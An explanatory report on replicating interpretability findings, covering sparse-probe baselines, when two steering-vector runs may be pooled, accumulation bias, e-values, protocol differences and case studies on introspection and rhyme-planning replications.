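Two parts of the revision isolate the role of the standard methods. In the grammar case study, the dataset stayed the same, and the sparse probe lost its apparent advantage once the researchers examined logistic regression as closely as the sparse probe. The second part tests probes that read a whole text rather than only its last token (a word or word fragment). Reading the whole text raised the sparse probes' win rate from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the standard methods were still reading only the last token. When the researchers let the standard methods use the whole text too, the sparse probes' win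 rate fell to 8.7%.

Testing on new questions alone probably wouldn't have exposed the weak baseline. If the team had repeated its 2024 protocol on 60 new datasets, the sparse probes might well have won about as often as before, because both studies would have compared them with the same weak baseline. The team found the problem by changing the protocol, and its practical knowledge helped it see where to look.

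Neither post mentions a preregistered rule. One might have changed even the first verdict, since the sparse probes failed to win 73% of the scarce-data comparisons. It would also have limited how the team searched for stronger competitors. Kantamneni and Engels describe a pattern in which sparse probes looked promising until the researchers "tried hard to find a strong baseline method". Repeatedly improving only one side of a comparison makes the other side likely to lose. This is defensible here because a new tool is useful only if it beats the best existing one, but the sparse probes deserved a similar effort.

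A commenter on the 2025 post made the related objection that the team had used the same layer for every task, while a concept might be easy to read from a few features at another layer. Ordinary probes would suffer less from a badly chosen layer because they can combine many weak signals. Another commenter agreed that this could favour ordinary probes but doubted it would make much difference.

The negative result is more credible because the authors hoped for the opposite, at least at first. They write that they "really wanted SAEs to win". They later came to see a rigorous negative result as a contribution in its own right, which is healthy but also means they had less to lose if SAEs failed.

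Later work has not settled the question. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders help detect harmful intent in prompts unlike those used for training, and also reported a negative result. But Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda co-wrote both this work and the 2025 paper, so it is not an independent replication.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, calls the practical value of sparse autoencoder features for such tasks "contested". It argues that earlier evaluations may have underestimated the features by using mostly clean labels and test data similar to the training data. This criticism does not fit Kantamneni and Engels's work very well, since they tested corrupted labels and unfamiliar data. Goodfire also releases its own sparse autoencoders, so it too has a stake in the answer.

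## Whether the two runs may be pooled

In the invented example, the steering team measured a gain of 12 points on 50 questions and, with the same vector, a gain of 3 points on 200 new ones. Pooling all 250 questions would give a more precise estimate than either run alone, but that estimate would tend to be too high if the team ran the follow-up only because the first result was significant.

### One estimate from two runs

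The usual method, inverse-variance weighting, gives more weight to the more precise run. If the gains are g₁ and g₂ and their standard errors are s₁ and s₂, each run has a weight of w = 1/s², and

pooled gain = (w₁g₁ + w₂g₂) / (w₁ + w₂)

standard error = 1 / √(w₁ + w₂)

The squared standard errors are 32 for the original run and 8 for the follow-up, so the follow-up gets four times the weight. The pooled gain is (12 + 4 × 3) / 5 = 4.8 points, with a standard error of 2.53 and a 95% interval from −0.2 to 9.8.

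Pooling the two runs gives a standard error of 2.53, only slightly lower than the 2.83 from the follow-up alone. The team could have reached the same precision by writing 50 more new questions.

The calculation treats both runs as estimates of one common gain. *Meta-analysis to integrate effect sizes within a paper* (Ueno, Fastrich and Murayama, 2016) explains that under this "fixed-effect" assumption, two studies with unlimited data would give exactly the same answer. The whole 9-point gap between the invented runs would then be due to chance. The assumption is plausible if the team used the same vector and the same kind of questions, but much less so if it made a new vector for the follow-up. Both runs also have to measure the gain in the same way, and some differences in protocol rule out pooling altogether.

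The standard errors must also be correct, because they set the weights. If the 200 new questions came from 20 templates, with the correlation of 0.2 used earlier, the follow-up's standard error would be 4.73. The original run's share of the total weight would then rise from 20% to 41%, and the pooled gain would rise from 4.8 to 6.7 points.

Finally, the two runs can be pooled only if the original would have been included whatever its result. A team that would have dropped the vector after a weak first result does not meet this condition.

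### When the first result prompts the second

Suppose the vector's true gain is 4.8 points, and the team runs a follow-up only if the original gain is positive and significant. With 50 questions, the original gain must exceed 11.1 points, which happens 13% of the time. The average of these selected results is

4.8 + 5.66 × φ(a) / (1 − Φ(a)), where a = (11.1 − 4.8) / 5.66 = 1.11

Here φ(a) is the height of the standard normal curve at a, and 1 − Φ(a) is the area under the curve to the right of a. The ratio is about 1.61, so the selected originals average 13.9 points, almost three times the true gain. A follow-up with 200 questions would average 4.8 points. The pooled estimate would average 0.2 × 13.9 + 0.8 × 4.8 = 6.6 points, which is more than a third too high.

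This bias can arise even when no one hides a study. In *Accumulation Bias in meta-analysis*, ter Schure and Grünwald (2019) distinguish it from publication bias, which distorts individual published studies. The follow-up here is unbiased, because the team decided to run it before seeing its data. But a follow-up is more likely to be run after a lucky first run, so the two runs taken together are biased.

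The consequences are more serious if the vector does nothing. Let Z₁ and Z₂ be the two gains divided by their standard errors. For runs with n₁ and n₂ questions that are equally variable, the pooled test statistic is

Z = √(n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)) × Z₁ + √(n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)) × Z₂

The pooled result is significant and positive if its z-score exceeds 1.96. If Z₁ and Z₂ are the z-scores of the original and the follow-up, this requires Z₂ > 2.77 − Z₁ when the runs are the same size, and Z₂ > 2.19 − Z₁/2 when the original has 50 questions and the follow-up has 200. If the vector does nothing, Z₂ follows a standard normal distribution, so we can calculate the chance of a significant positive pooled result for any Z₁.

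| Original result, Z₁ | Follow-up of equal size | Follow-up four times as large |
|---|---|---|
| 1.96 (barely significant) | 21% | 11% |
| 2.34 (the average significant original) | 33% | 15% |
| 3.00 | 59% | 24% |
| Average over all positive significant originals | 34% | 16% |

The last row weights each possible Z₁ above 1.96 by how often it occurs when there is no effect. Without the selection, both figures would be 2.5%. If the original run had Z₁ = 3, an equal-sized follow-up could show a slight loss and the pooled result would still be significant.

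The invented follow-up nearly illustrates the problem with pooling. Its 3-point gain fell just short of the 3.2 points needed for a significant result when pooled with the original's 12-point gain. By itself, the follow-up would have needed a gain of 5.5 points.

Ueno and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. When the first study was a false positive, pooling it with a second study still gave a significant result in about 22–50% of cases, depending on the method and sample size. The share fell as they added studies but was still slightly above 5% after the eighth.

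These percentages describe only vectors that reach a follow-up. If 1,000 vectors with no effect were each tested fairly on 50 questions, about 25 would have a significant positive result. Of these, eight or nine would still be significant after pooling with a follow-up of equal size, and about four after pooling with a follow-up of 200 questions. On average, fewer than one would have a significant positive result in the follow-up alone. A laboratory that keeps track of all 1,000 might accept four false positives, but readers are worse off because they see only the 25 that had a follow-up. If the team also chose each vector's best result from 110 settings on the test questions, many more than 25 would reach a follow-up.

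If the team followed up every positive significant original result and no others, it could correct for the selection by raising the threshold for the pooled Z from 1.96 to about 2.8, which would restore the 2.5% error rate. But this correction removes the advantage of pooling. After an original gain of 12 points, the follow-up would need a gain of about 5.9 points, compared with 5.5 if it were tested alone.

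Few teams follow such a strict rule. In one example, ter Schure and Grünwald assume that researchers always repeat a significant positive result, never repeat a significant negative one, and repeat one in ten nonsignificant results. With two equal studies, this raises the false-positive rate of the usual two-sided pooled test from 5% to 10%. They argue more broadly that nobody can fully reconstruct how earlier results influenced later studies, or therefore calculate the right correction.

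### The dispute over pooling one's own studies

Psychologists call it "internal meta-analysis" when researchers pool the studies within their own paper. Goh, Hall and Rosenthal (2016), in *Mini Meta-Analysis of Your Own Studies*, encourage it even for a few studies. They think researchers avoid it in the mistaken belief that it is illegitimate with so few studies, or too complicated for non-experts.

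One argument for pooling is that counting significant results wastes information. In the invented runs, "one significant, one not" is a poor summary of 12 ± 11 and 3 ± 5.5. *Internal meta-analysis*, a section of a textbook by Daniel Nettle, advises researchers to combine their effect sizes instead of counting significant results. It adds that a researcher's own studies tend to be more alike than studies from different papers.

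Supporters of pooling also hope that researchers will publish more of their weak results if these can be combined. *99% Impossible* (Vosgerau, Simonsohn and colleagues, 2019) describes a paper in which only two of 18 studies were significant but the pooled effect had p < 0.001. The editor who accepted that paper called it a template for what top journals should publish.

Ueno and colleagues object that a researcher who pools after every study and stops once the result is significant has had several chances at a false positive. Ueno and colleagues reviewed 16 papers that used internal meta-analysis, and none explained how the researchers chose the number of studies. In half of the papers, the individual studies and the pooled result differed in whether they were significant, and in most of those the pooled p-value was close to 0.05. They stress that these findings do not prove anyone stopped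 because the pooled result had become significant.

Vosgerau and colleagues go further and call internal meta-analysis the most harmful of the reforms proposed for psychology. They argue mainly that pooling averages out random errors but not biases in the same direction. If trying a few analyses of each study gives a single study a false-positive rate of 8%, pooling ten such studies gives a rate of 83%. Even pooling five studies that each report the better of two analyses gives a rate of 20%.

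They also argue that pooling may not bring all weak results into the open, because researchers may retrieve only those that support the published finding. Suppose a published study has p = 0.049 and two unpublished ones have p = 0.20, one in each direction. Adding both makes the pooled result non-significant, but adding only the favourable one lowers the p-value to 0.021.

A false pooled result is also hard to overturn, even with a careful replication. Vosgerau and colleagues took false-positive pools of ten studies and added an unbiased eleventh. The pooled result stayed significant in 89% of cases when the new study was the same size as each of the others, and in 54% when it was as large as all ten combined.

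The 83% figure overstates the danger for a team with two runs. A follow-up on new questions with a preregistered rule should not have the bias that Vosgerau and colleagues describe, and the original run gets only a fifth of the weight in the invented example. If tuning had added 10 points to the original gain, it would add 2 to the pooled gain. Their argument applies more strongly to a team that pools ten small steering experiments after choosing a layer separately in each.

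Supporters can partly answer this criticism by pointing to Geoff Cumming, who did much to popularize internal meta-analysis. He recommended it for estimating the size of an effect and rejected significance tests altogether. Ueno and colleagues accept that their criticism does not contradict this, but they point out that people still check whether the interval includes zero. A more basic problem is that the estimate is biased when a significant original result prompted the follow-up. A team that reports 6.6 points when the true gain is 4.8 has overstated the effect whether or not it performs a test.

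A reviewer also objected to Vosgerau and colleagues' simulations because researchers might look for a significant analysis but return to the planned one if they found none, which would leave much less bias in the pool. Vosgerau and colleagues consider this unrealistic, because someone who prefers the more favourable analysis when writing up a study will probably still prefer it when pooling.

The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests, because even the critics accept pooling under strict conditions. Vosgerau and colleagues require researchers to preregister every study, follow each plan in all essential respects, and decide which studies to include before running any of them. Most interpretability teams cannot meet these conditions, because their original run was exploratory. They can still report a pooled estimate beside the separate ones and explain why they ran the follow-up,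 but they should not use the pooled estimate to decide whether the effect replicated.

### Valid ways to use both runs

The simplest solution is to judge the follow-up alone. Ueno and colleagues recommend this especially when a significant first study prompted the second. This discards the information in the first 50 questions, but the test is valid no matter how the team produced the original result.

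A team can also require both runs to be positive and significant. A vector that does nothing would pass two fair tests only once in 1,600 attempts. But if the team follows up only vectors that were significant in the original run, they have all passed the first test already, so the rule is the same as judging the follow-up alone. The rule is also hard for a working vector to meet. With 50 questions in one run and 200 in the other, a vector with a true gain of 5 points would pass both tests only 6% of the time.

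A preplanned two-stage combination test uses the data more efficiently. Before the original run, the team fixes how it will combine the two results, for example with the formula for Z above. After seeing the first result, it may abandon the vector if the result is poor, or change the size of the follow-up, but it must keep the original weights. If the team can declare success only after both stages, the usual threshold of 1.96 remains valid.

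If the team also wants to be able to declare success after the first stage, it needs a stricter threshold, because it has two chances to pass. With two stages of equal size, a two-sided test at p < 0.029 each time keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%. Clinical trials use such thresholds so that researchers can stop early.

The combination test controls errors across all vectors that enter the plan, including those abandoned after the first stage. For the first stage to be fair, the layer and strength must therefore already have been chosen on other questions. The invented team cannot adopt such a plan after the fact, and the plan would not have helped much anyway, because the team's combined Z is 1.90.

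E-values are more flexible. An e-value can be understood as the payout from a one-dollar bet against the claim that the vector does nothing. The terms must be such that, if the claim is true, the average payout is no more than one dollar. Ter Schure and Grünwald show that a likelihood ratio meets this condition. It is the probability of the data under a specific alternative, such as a gain of 5 points, divided by their probability under no gain. For a measured gain g with standard error s and an alternative of δ points, the ratio is

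exp((δg − δ²/2) / s²)

If the team had chosen δ = 5 before the original run, the first payout would be exp((60 − 12.5) / 32), or about 4.4, and the follow-up's would be exp((15 − 12.5) / 8), or about 1.4. Reinvesting the first payout in the second bet multiplies the two, giving about 6.0. If the vector does nothing, the chance that this product ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, so 20 is the usual threshold. The product in this invented example is well below 20.

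The team may multiply e-values if each new bet is fair given everything already known. It can therefore look at the original result before deciding whether to run a follow-up, how large to make it and what alternative to bet on. But it must fix the terms of each bet before seeing that bet's data. If it had trusted its first result and bet the second time on a gain of 12 points, the follow-up's e-value would have been 0.01, which would have reduced the combined e-value to a hundredth of the original.

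The first bet must be fair too. If the team tried 110 settings and kept the highest payout, useless vectors would pay out more than one dollar on average, and multiplying the payouts would carry this error into the final figure. The team could instead use the average payout across all 110 settings, which is fair because it is the same as splitting the dollar equally among them.

As with the combination test, the guarantee covers every vector the team starts with, including those it never follows up. Ter Schure and Grünwald say explicitly that the guarantee means little if nobody keeps track of the vectors that were dropped. A reader who is shown only the successful originals is looking at bets that are already ahead. In the invented example, the follow-up needed a payout of only 4.5 after the first run for the product to reach 20.

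For such a reader, ter Schure and Grünwald suggest combining the likelihood ratio with a prior estimate of how often effects are real. If one vector in ten produces a gain of 5 points and the rest do nothing, the prior odds are 1 to 9. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 6.0 gives odds of about 2 to 3, or a 40% probability that this vector works. The decision to run the follow-up depended only on the original data, which the calculation already includes, so it does not change the result. The result does depend on the assumed share of working vectors, and few teams know the true share.

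### Run as a factor

The team can fit a model that lets the gain differ between runs instead of assuming one common gain. If run is a fixed factor, the model simply returns the two separate gains and the 9-point difference between them. If run is a random factor, the model estimates the average gain over all the runs the team might have done.

The random version adds a variance between runs, written τ², to each squared standard error, so the weights become

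w = 1 / (s² + τ²)

A common method estimates τ², the variance in true gains between runs, from how much the results differ beyond what chance would explain. For the invented runs it gives 20.5, which is a standard deviation of 4.5 points. The pooled gain is then 6.2 points, with an interval from −2.3 to 14.6.

Treating run as a random factor adds the same variance to both runs, which makes their weights more equal and raises the original's share from 20% to 35%. The wider interval better reflects the differences between runs, but if the original result was inflated, the extra weight biases the pooled estimate further. The same problem arises whenever the original is the smaller run.

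Two runs also give a very imprecise estimate of τ, because they provide only one difference. A 95% interval for τ extends from 0 to about 200 points, although the gain itself cannot exceed 100. Ueno and colleagues warn that random-effects models can produce too many false positives when studies are few and differ a lot.

The team needs more runs to estimate variation properly. Ten sets of 20 new questions, each set from a different source, would show how much results vary by source, but not how much they vary between a run in June and one in October.

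### Pooling in "Not One Belief"

Pooling changed a verdict in *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026), which mostly concerns model behaviour but also includes a probe. Tran asked language models trivia questions, asked again when they were wrong, and counted an answer that was still wrong as a persistent error. Qwen2.5-7B made 81 such errors in the main test. Asking three more times repaired two of them and starting a fresh chat repaired none, but a message that contained the correct answer repaired 75–95%.

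Tran then preregistered two replications covering four models in total. The claim would fail for a model if any message that didn't contain an answer repaired 15% or more of that model's persistent errors. Every observed rate in both replications was below 15%.

The rule was easy to pass with a small sample because it used the observed rate and ignored the interval. For example, 9 repairs out of 61 persistent errors is 14.8%, which passes, but the 95% interval extends to 26%. Tran acknowledges that an observed rate below 15% is weaker evidence than an interval entirely below 15%.

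A post hoc rerun with about 300 new persistent errors per model used the stricter test, which required the whole interval to be below 15%. Asking again, starting a fresh chat and offering the option to abstain all passed easily, with at most 6 repairs in 269. The "empty elicit", Tran's term for a message that prompts the model for another answer without suggesting one, did not pass.

| Repairs after the empty elicit | Llama-3-8B | Upper bound | Qwen2.5-32B | Upper bound |
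|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second preregistered replication | 15 of 160 | 14.9% | 6 of 61 | 19.8% |
| Post hoc rerun | 35 of 298 | 15.9% | 32 of 269 | 16.3% |
| Pooled | 50 of 458 | 14.1% | 38 of 330 | 15.4% |

For Llama, the rerun alone does not exclude 15%, but the pooled data do. For Qwen2.5-32B, even the pooled data do not.

Llama's two repair rates, 9.4% and 11.7%, are similar enough to come from a common rate. But the pooled test was much easier to pass than a test on the new errors alone. To rule out a true repair rate of 15%, the rerun could have had at most 32 repairs on its own, or 38 when pooled with the earlier 15 out of 160. It had 35, so it passed only when pooled. If Llama's true repair rate were 15%, the rerun would have passed about 2% of the time alone and about 16% of the time when pooled with the earlier result.

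The preregistered verdict for Llama does not depend on pooling the two runs, because the rule for reaching it required only an observed rate below 15%. The stronger claim that the true rate is below 15% relies on pooling, so it is less secure than the pooled upper bound of 14.1% suggests.

The choice of which earlier data to pool mattered less. The pooled total excludes 61 persistent errors by Llama from the first replication, where a formatting fault had produced most of the apparent repairs. No message without an answer had repaired more than 9 of those 61 errors, so including them would have raised the upper bound to at most 14.4%.

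The scorer made a bigger difference. Tran's preregistered scorer looked for the correct answer in the model's reply. When an AI model judged the replies instead, with a further reading where the two disagreed, Llama's repairs in the second replication rose from 15 to 24 of 160, which is exactly 15%, so the claim would have failed. But under the new labels, nine of the 24 answers had been correct from the start, and redefining the persistent errors to match gave 15 of 149, with an upper bound of 15.9%. The pooled interval covers only sampling error, so it does not include this uncertainty.

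Agreement across many tests can come from a shared bias, as the probe result shows. Tran trained a probe to tell from a model's activations whether its first answer was correct, froze the probe, and applied it again after the user's next message. The probe's output rose on persistent errors, as if the wrong answers had become more likely to be right. This happened in all 24 combinations of model and dataset. Tran interpreted it as a sign that the probe tracks the answer a model sticks to, whether or not that answer is true.

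But the probe had been trained on the same questions, though only on the model's first answers. In a post hoc check, Tran divided the questions into five groups and tested each group with a probe trained on the other four. Because this check used refitted probes, it did not test the original frozen probe.

On Qwen2.5-7B, the average rise after the model was asked again shrank only from 0.38 to 0.32, on a scale from 0 to 1. On Llama, the rise was 0.20, with an interval from 0.13 to 0.28. The other four models did not show a reliable rise. On Qwen2-7B, the rise was 0.07, with an interval that included zero, and on Mistral and Phi-4 the output fell. On Qwen2.5-14B, the output fell when the user asked again but rose when the user agreed with the answer.

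## What a failure shows when the protocols differ

So far the hypothetical steering team has changed only its questions, but real follow-ups usually change more. By the second run, the team may have a newer scorer, a tidier system prompt or different software for running the model. If the gain then falls from 12 points to 3, the new questions are only one possible cause.

The prediction of a gain near 12 points depended on both the team's claim and some auxiliary assumptions: that the new questions are of the kind the claim covers, that the code adds the vector at the right layer and strength, and that the scorer can distinguish truthful answers from untruthful ones. If the prediction fails, the claim or at least one of these assumptions is false, but the failure doesn't show which. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem.

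Logic alone therefore never forces the team to give up its claim. But some assumptions are much more doubtful than others, and the team can test most of them separately.

### The argument over unfaithful replications

Psychologists argued about differing protocols after the Reproducibility Project, in which 36% of the replications gave a significant result. Gilbert, King and colleagues (2016) objected in *Science* that many replications were unfaithful to the original studies. One original study asked Israelis to imagine the consequences of military service, while its replication asked Americans to imagine the consequences of a honeymoon. When the original authors had endorsed the new protocol in advance, 59.7% of replications succeeded, compared with 15.4% of the others.

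Anderson, Bahník and colleagues (2016) replied on behalf of the project that this was only a correlation. An author who privately doubts a finding may be slower to endorse an attempt to repeat it, so the protocol may not have caused the failure.

*Many Labs 5* (Ebersole and colleagues, 2020) tested the objection. The researchers took ten of the project's replications whose designs had worried the original authors, revised the protocols with help from expert reviewers, and ran the old and revised versions in several laboratories. The median effect, measured as a correlation, was 0.04 with the old protocols and 0.05 with the revised ones, compared with 0.37 in the original studies.

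In these ten cases, better protocols recovered almost none of the lost effect. The effects may have been close to zero all along, in which case no revision could have recovered them, so protocols could still matter elsewhere. Researchers can settle a complaint that a replication failed because of its protocol by running both protocols, as was done here.

### Allowing for variation between protocols

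Suppose the true gain varies between reasonable protocols with a standard deviation of 5 points. Each run then has a protocol deviation of its own, and the standard error of the difference between the runs rises from 6.32 to

√(5.66² + 2.83² + 5² + 5²) = 9.49

The prediction interval around the original 12-point gain widens from between −0.4 and 24.4 to between −6.6 and 30.6. A follow-up gain of 3 points is well inside the wider interval, and even a loss of 6 points is inside it. More questions would not help much, because even with unlimited questions in both runs, the two gains would have to differ by almost 14 points to be significantly different.

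A team that uses this wider interval to defend its claim has to widen the interval for the original result as well. When the original 12-point gain is treated as an estimate of the average gain across reasonable protocols, its standard error rises from 5.66 to 7.55 and its p-value from 0.034 to 0.11. If protocols vary enough to explain the failed replication, the original result was not good evidence for a claim about protocols in general.

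The team cannot assume a standard deviation of 5 without evidence, because it could explain away any result by assuming a large enough value. It can estimate the variation by running the same vector on the same questions with, say, ten wordings of the system prompt.

### What pass-or-fail verdicts hide

Reporting only whether each replication succeeded hides variation between protocols. Buzbas and Devezer (2026), in *The Difference Between "Replicable" and "Not Replicable" Is Not Itself Scientifically Replicable*, work out what researchers can learn from such verdicts about inexact replications, which differ from the original in more than their random sample.

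In their more realistic model, each replication has its own probability of success and produces one verdict. Suppose ten teams each test a vector under a different protocol, and six succeed. Every protocol might succeed 60% of the time, or the vector might always work under 60% of protocols and never under the rest. Either way, each new protocol has a 60% chance of success, so we can't distinguish the two cases with one verdict per protocol, however many protocols we test. We could distinguish them by running each protocol twice, because the two verdicts would agree 52% of the time in the first case and always in the second.

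In their other model, all the replications share one set of choices. Let μ be the average success rate over all protocols that the theory allows, and ρ the correlation between verdicts that comes from sharing those choices. With m replications, the variance of the estimated success rate is

μ(1 − μ) × [1/m + ρ(m − 1)/m]

If μ is 0.5 and ρ is 0.1, twenty replications give a standard error of 0.19, compared with 0.11 if ρ were zero. With ρ at 0.1, no number of replications would bring the standard error below 0.16.

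Buzbas and Devezer regard this second model as an idealization, because separate laboratories make different choices. But it may describe a single team fairly well, since a team tends to make the same choices in each run. Ten successes on ten question sets would then show mainly that the effect is reliable under that team's protocol.

Their broader conclusion, that replication rates cannot separate reliable findings from unreliable ones, is harder to accept. In their own realistic model, the estimated average rate becomes precise as verdicts accumulate, and only the variation between protocols remains unknown. Researchers can estimate that variation if teams publish each gain with its standard error, not just a verdict.

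### When "the protocol differed" is an explanation

A difference in protocol explains a failed replication only if the explanation predicts a result that nobody has seen yet. If a team member thinks the new system prompt weakened the vector, restoring the old prompt should bring back the gain on the new questions. Saying only that the set-up wasn't quite the same doesn't explain the failure, because it leads to no such prediction.

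If the gain returns with the old system prompt, the team can make the narrower claim that its vector works with that prompt. If the gain stays at 3 points, the change of prompt doesn't explain the failure, and the original claim is more doubtful than before. If the team then keeps naming other differences without testing any of them, its claim ends up covering only its first run.

### Bridge runs

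Suppose a follow-up used both new questions and a new protocol. Two more runs would separate the effects of these changes: one with the old questions and the new protocol, and one with the new questions and the old protocol. The team should also rerun the old questions with the old protocol to check that the original gain still appears.

| Old questions, old protocol | Old questions, new protocol | New questions, old protocol | New questions, new protocol | Likely explanation |
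|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 3 | 3 | The questions: luck, tuning or a difference in kind |
| 12 | 3 | 12 | 3 | Something in the new protocol |
| 12 | 12 | 12 | 3 | A clash between the two, such as a new scorer that misreads answers to the new questions |
| 12 | 3 | 3 | 3 | An effect that needs both the old questions and the old protocol, perhaps because the team tuned them together |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | An error in the original run, or a change in the model or software since then |

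Real results will be less tidy, partly because the design detects effects of the protocol much better than effects of the questions. The team can compare protocols on the same 250 questions, so if the gains under the two protocols have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error is 1.6 points. The comparison between old and new questions has a standard error of about 6 points because the questions are different. A 9-point drop would therefore be unmistakable between protocols but could be chance between question sets.

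If the team changed several parts of the protocol, it can restore them one at a time, starting with the one that takes the least work. It can restore the original scorer without running the model again if it saved the model's answers. The run with the old questions is useful only for diagnosis, because those questions may have shaped the original result.

### The same scenarios in new words

*When Should Enterprise Policy Decisions Be Learned*, an October 2026 study of model behaviour, uses some elements of a bridge design. In the study, a Korean business assistant reads a company policy and a request, then picks one of seven actions, such as answering, calling a software tool or refusing. A program generated 300 scenarios and computed the correct action for each, and two commercial models wrote the scenarios as text.

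After seeing their results, the researchers had two open models write up the scenarios again with the same underlying facts and correct actions. They dropped 52 scenarios that failed a quality check in at least one version, which left 248.

One finding largely disappeared with the new wording. Without reasoning first, the assistant originally made 12.4 percentage points more of the required tool calls when it gave its decision as a single token than when it wrote out a structured answer (interval 4.5 to 20.2). With the new wording, the advantage was 2.6 points (−5.3 to 10.5).

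The missing scenarios might have explained this, because they were harder than the others. The researchers therefore recalculated the original result on the 248 remaining scenarios and still found an advantage of 10.5 points (2.6 to 18.4). They concluded that the effect was specific to the original wording. The subset check rules out the missing scenarios as the explanation, but the difference could still be due to chance. If the two estimates were independent, the gap of 7.9 points between them would have a p-value of about 0.17. A paired test on the shared scenarios would be more informative.

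A registered verdict also changed, although the estimate behind it moved only slightly. The researchers asked whether extra training on difficult decisions reduces the benefit of reasoning before answering. In the original wording, reasoning helped by 4.9 points less after this training than after a comparison training (interval 1.7 to 8.1), and the verdict was "substitution". In the new wording, the difference was 3.4 points, the interval just reached zero, and the verdict became "reasoning covers the supervision gap".

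The label changed because of the order of the checks. The rule first checks whether the two trained versions score within one point of each other when they reason, and it considers the interaction only if they don't. Their scores were that close only with the new wording, so the interaction wasn't checked there. Someone who read only the labels would see two different findings, even though the estimates were close, at −4.9 and −3.4.

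The same researchers measured the effect of rewriting alone with a second Korean version of the scenarios, which changed accuracy by 0.5 points when the assistant reasoned. Under the preregistered rule, a difference counted as an effect of language only if it was at least twice that size, so an English version that scored 0.8 points lower did not qualify. The invented team could use its ten system prompts in the same way.

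### Three tests of introspection

Follow-up studies in interpretability often change the model, and may also change the criterion for success. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) asked whether Anthropic's Claude models can notice interference with their own activations. Lindsey made a vector for each of 50 random words and added it to the model's activations while the model answered a question about whether it detected an "injected thought". To succeed, the model had to report the thought before mentioning the word, and then identify the word correctly.

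*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment on two of the largest open models. An independent researcher also tried it on Llama 3.1 405B, using two of Lindsey's concepts.

| Model | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Detecting the injection first, then naming the concept | About 20% of trials at the best layer and strength; no false alarms in 100 control trials |
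| Two large open models | Detection and naming, assessed separately | Detection without reliable naming; "apple" was the most common wrong guess |
| Llama 3.1 405B | A strict four-part standard modelled on Lindsey's | 0 of 400 injection trials; no false alarms in 80 control trials |

By Lindsey's standard, a model fails if it detects an injection but names the wrong concept, even though detection was the more surprising part of the claim. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), the later version of the study, points out that steered models tend to talk about the concept anyway, so what needs explaining is how they detect the injection. It suggests that they may detect unusual activations. Lederman and Mahowald's result fits this suggestion and mainly casts doubt on whether models can identify the concept. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models detect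 injections but asks whether this involves any representation of the model's own state or is just a reaction to an irregularity.

The 400 Llama trials cover only two concepts, at five strengths and with two prompts, so the result is less decisive than it looks. If Lindsey's 20% meant that one concept in five works every time, two concepts chosen at random would have a 64% chance of both failing. The two concepts had worked in Claude, but that doesn't guarantee they would work in another model.

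At high strengths Llama did name the concept, though in incoherent text, so the failure wasn't caused by an injection that had no effect. Other differences could still explain it, including compressed model weights and different injection software. The prompt may matter too. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a replication by Vogel in the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, where the tendency to answer "yes" depended largely on how the prompt was framed.

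The null result therefore counts against the idea that any large chat model can do this, but hardly at all against the claim about Opus 4.1. Connecting the two results would require testing the same two concepts on Opus with the Llama study's prompts and judge. Only Anthropic has access to Opus's activations, so only the original team can run that test.

### A rhyme effect with the right shape

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. After a line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the next line. Steering the model towards another word changed the ending only when done at the line break. In a test on 25 poems, the new word ended the line 70% of the time.

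Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tested this on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, in seven combinations of model, feature dictionary and rhyme. In all seven, steering worked at only one position, as in Claude. But that position was always at or next to the end of the prompt, immediately before the rhyme word, and never at the line break. Random features also had their greatest influence at the end of the prompt, though their influence was far weaker. The sharp peak in steering's effect therefore shows where steering most influences the next word, and a model that chooses its rhymes at the last moment would also produce it.

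Jacopin then removed some of the differences from the original protocol. The prompts in the first tests had ended just before the rhyme word, which left the model nothing to plan. In the next test, the prompt ended at the line break, and the model wrote the whole line. With steering at the line break, Gemma 2 2B began the line with the injected word in 703 of 720 cases, but the rhyme at the end did not follow.

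The result initially looked different under the registered scorer, which counted a rise from 21 to 38 in lines ending in the new rhyme (p = 0.03). But many of these lines contained the injected word, and such lines can pass the scorer without any planning. Among lines without that word, the count fell from 17 to 0. Jacopin did this recount after seeing the data and labels it exploratory.

The studies also searched for features differently. The original researchers traced features back from a finished line, while Jacopin looked for features that push the model towards rhyming words, a method that could miss a plan stored in another form. A further experiment avoided features by replacing Gemma's whole activation at the line break with one from a poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme switched in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, and the test could have detected a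 rate of 1.4%.

This result is good evidence that the line break does not carry the rhyme in Gemma 2 2B. It is weaker evidence against planning in general, because the model could still read the old rhyme word at the end of the previous line. The largest remaining difference is model size. Jacopin estimates that Claude 3.5 Haiku is a hundred to a thousand times larger than these models. Jacopin concludes that the tests did not recover the mechanism, but does not call it refuted.

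### Positive controls and a failed probe

A null result is easier to interpret if the researchers include a positive control, a test that should succeed whenever the instrument works. The steering team could add a second vector that reliably changes the model's answers, and check that the scorer detects the change.

By the earlier calculation, a failure counts against a claim by 9.5 to 1 if every run is sound, but by only 3.4 to 1 if one run in five is botched. A successful positive control brings the figure back towards 9.5.

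A failed control can also stop researchers from interpreting a result. In one test in the enterprise study, the researchers placed a false conclusion at the end of the model's reasoning and checked whether two methods of reading out its decision followed that conclusion. The registered minimum was 90% of cases, but one method followed the false conclusion in 10.3% and the other in 50.0%. The researchers declared the test void and reported no comparison between the methods.

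In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) had to work out whether a probe had failed because the information was absent or because the probe could not read it. Gemma 4 31B read written descriptions of small networks of paths and chose between routes A and B. Sion trained a probe on the activations just before the answer to identify a point along the route the model did not choose.

The preregistered test used 293 pairs of problems from 200 new families, and the probe had to get both problems in a pair right. It did so for 2.0% of pairs, while guessing would give about 2.8%. A simple method that used only the text and the model's choice scored 19.5%. The rule required the probe to beat four such baselines, and it beat one. This agreed with the probe's earlier score of 3.0% on the development problems.

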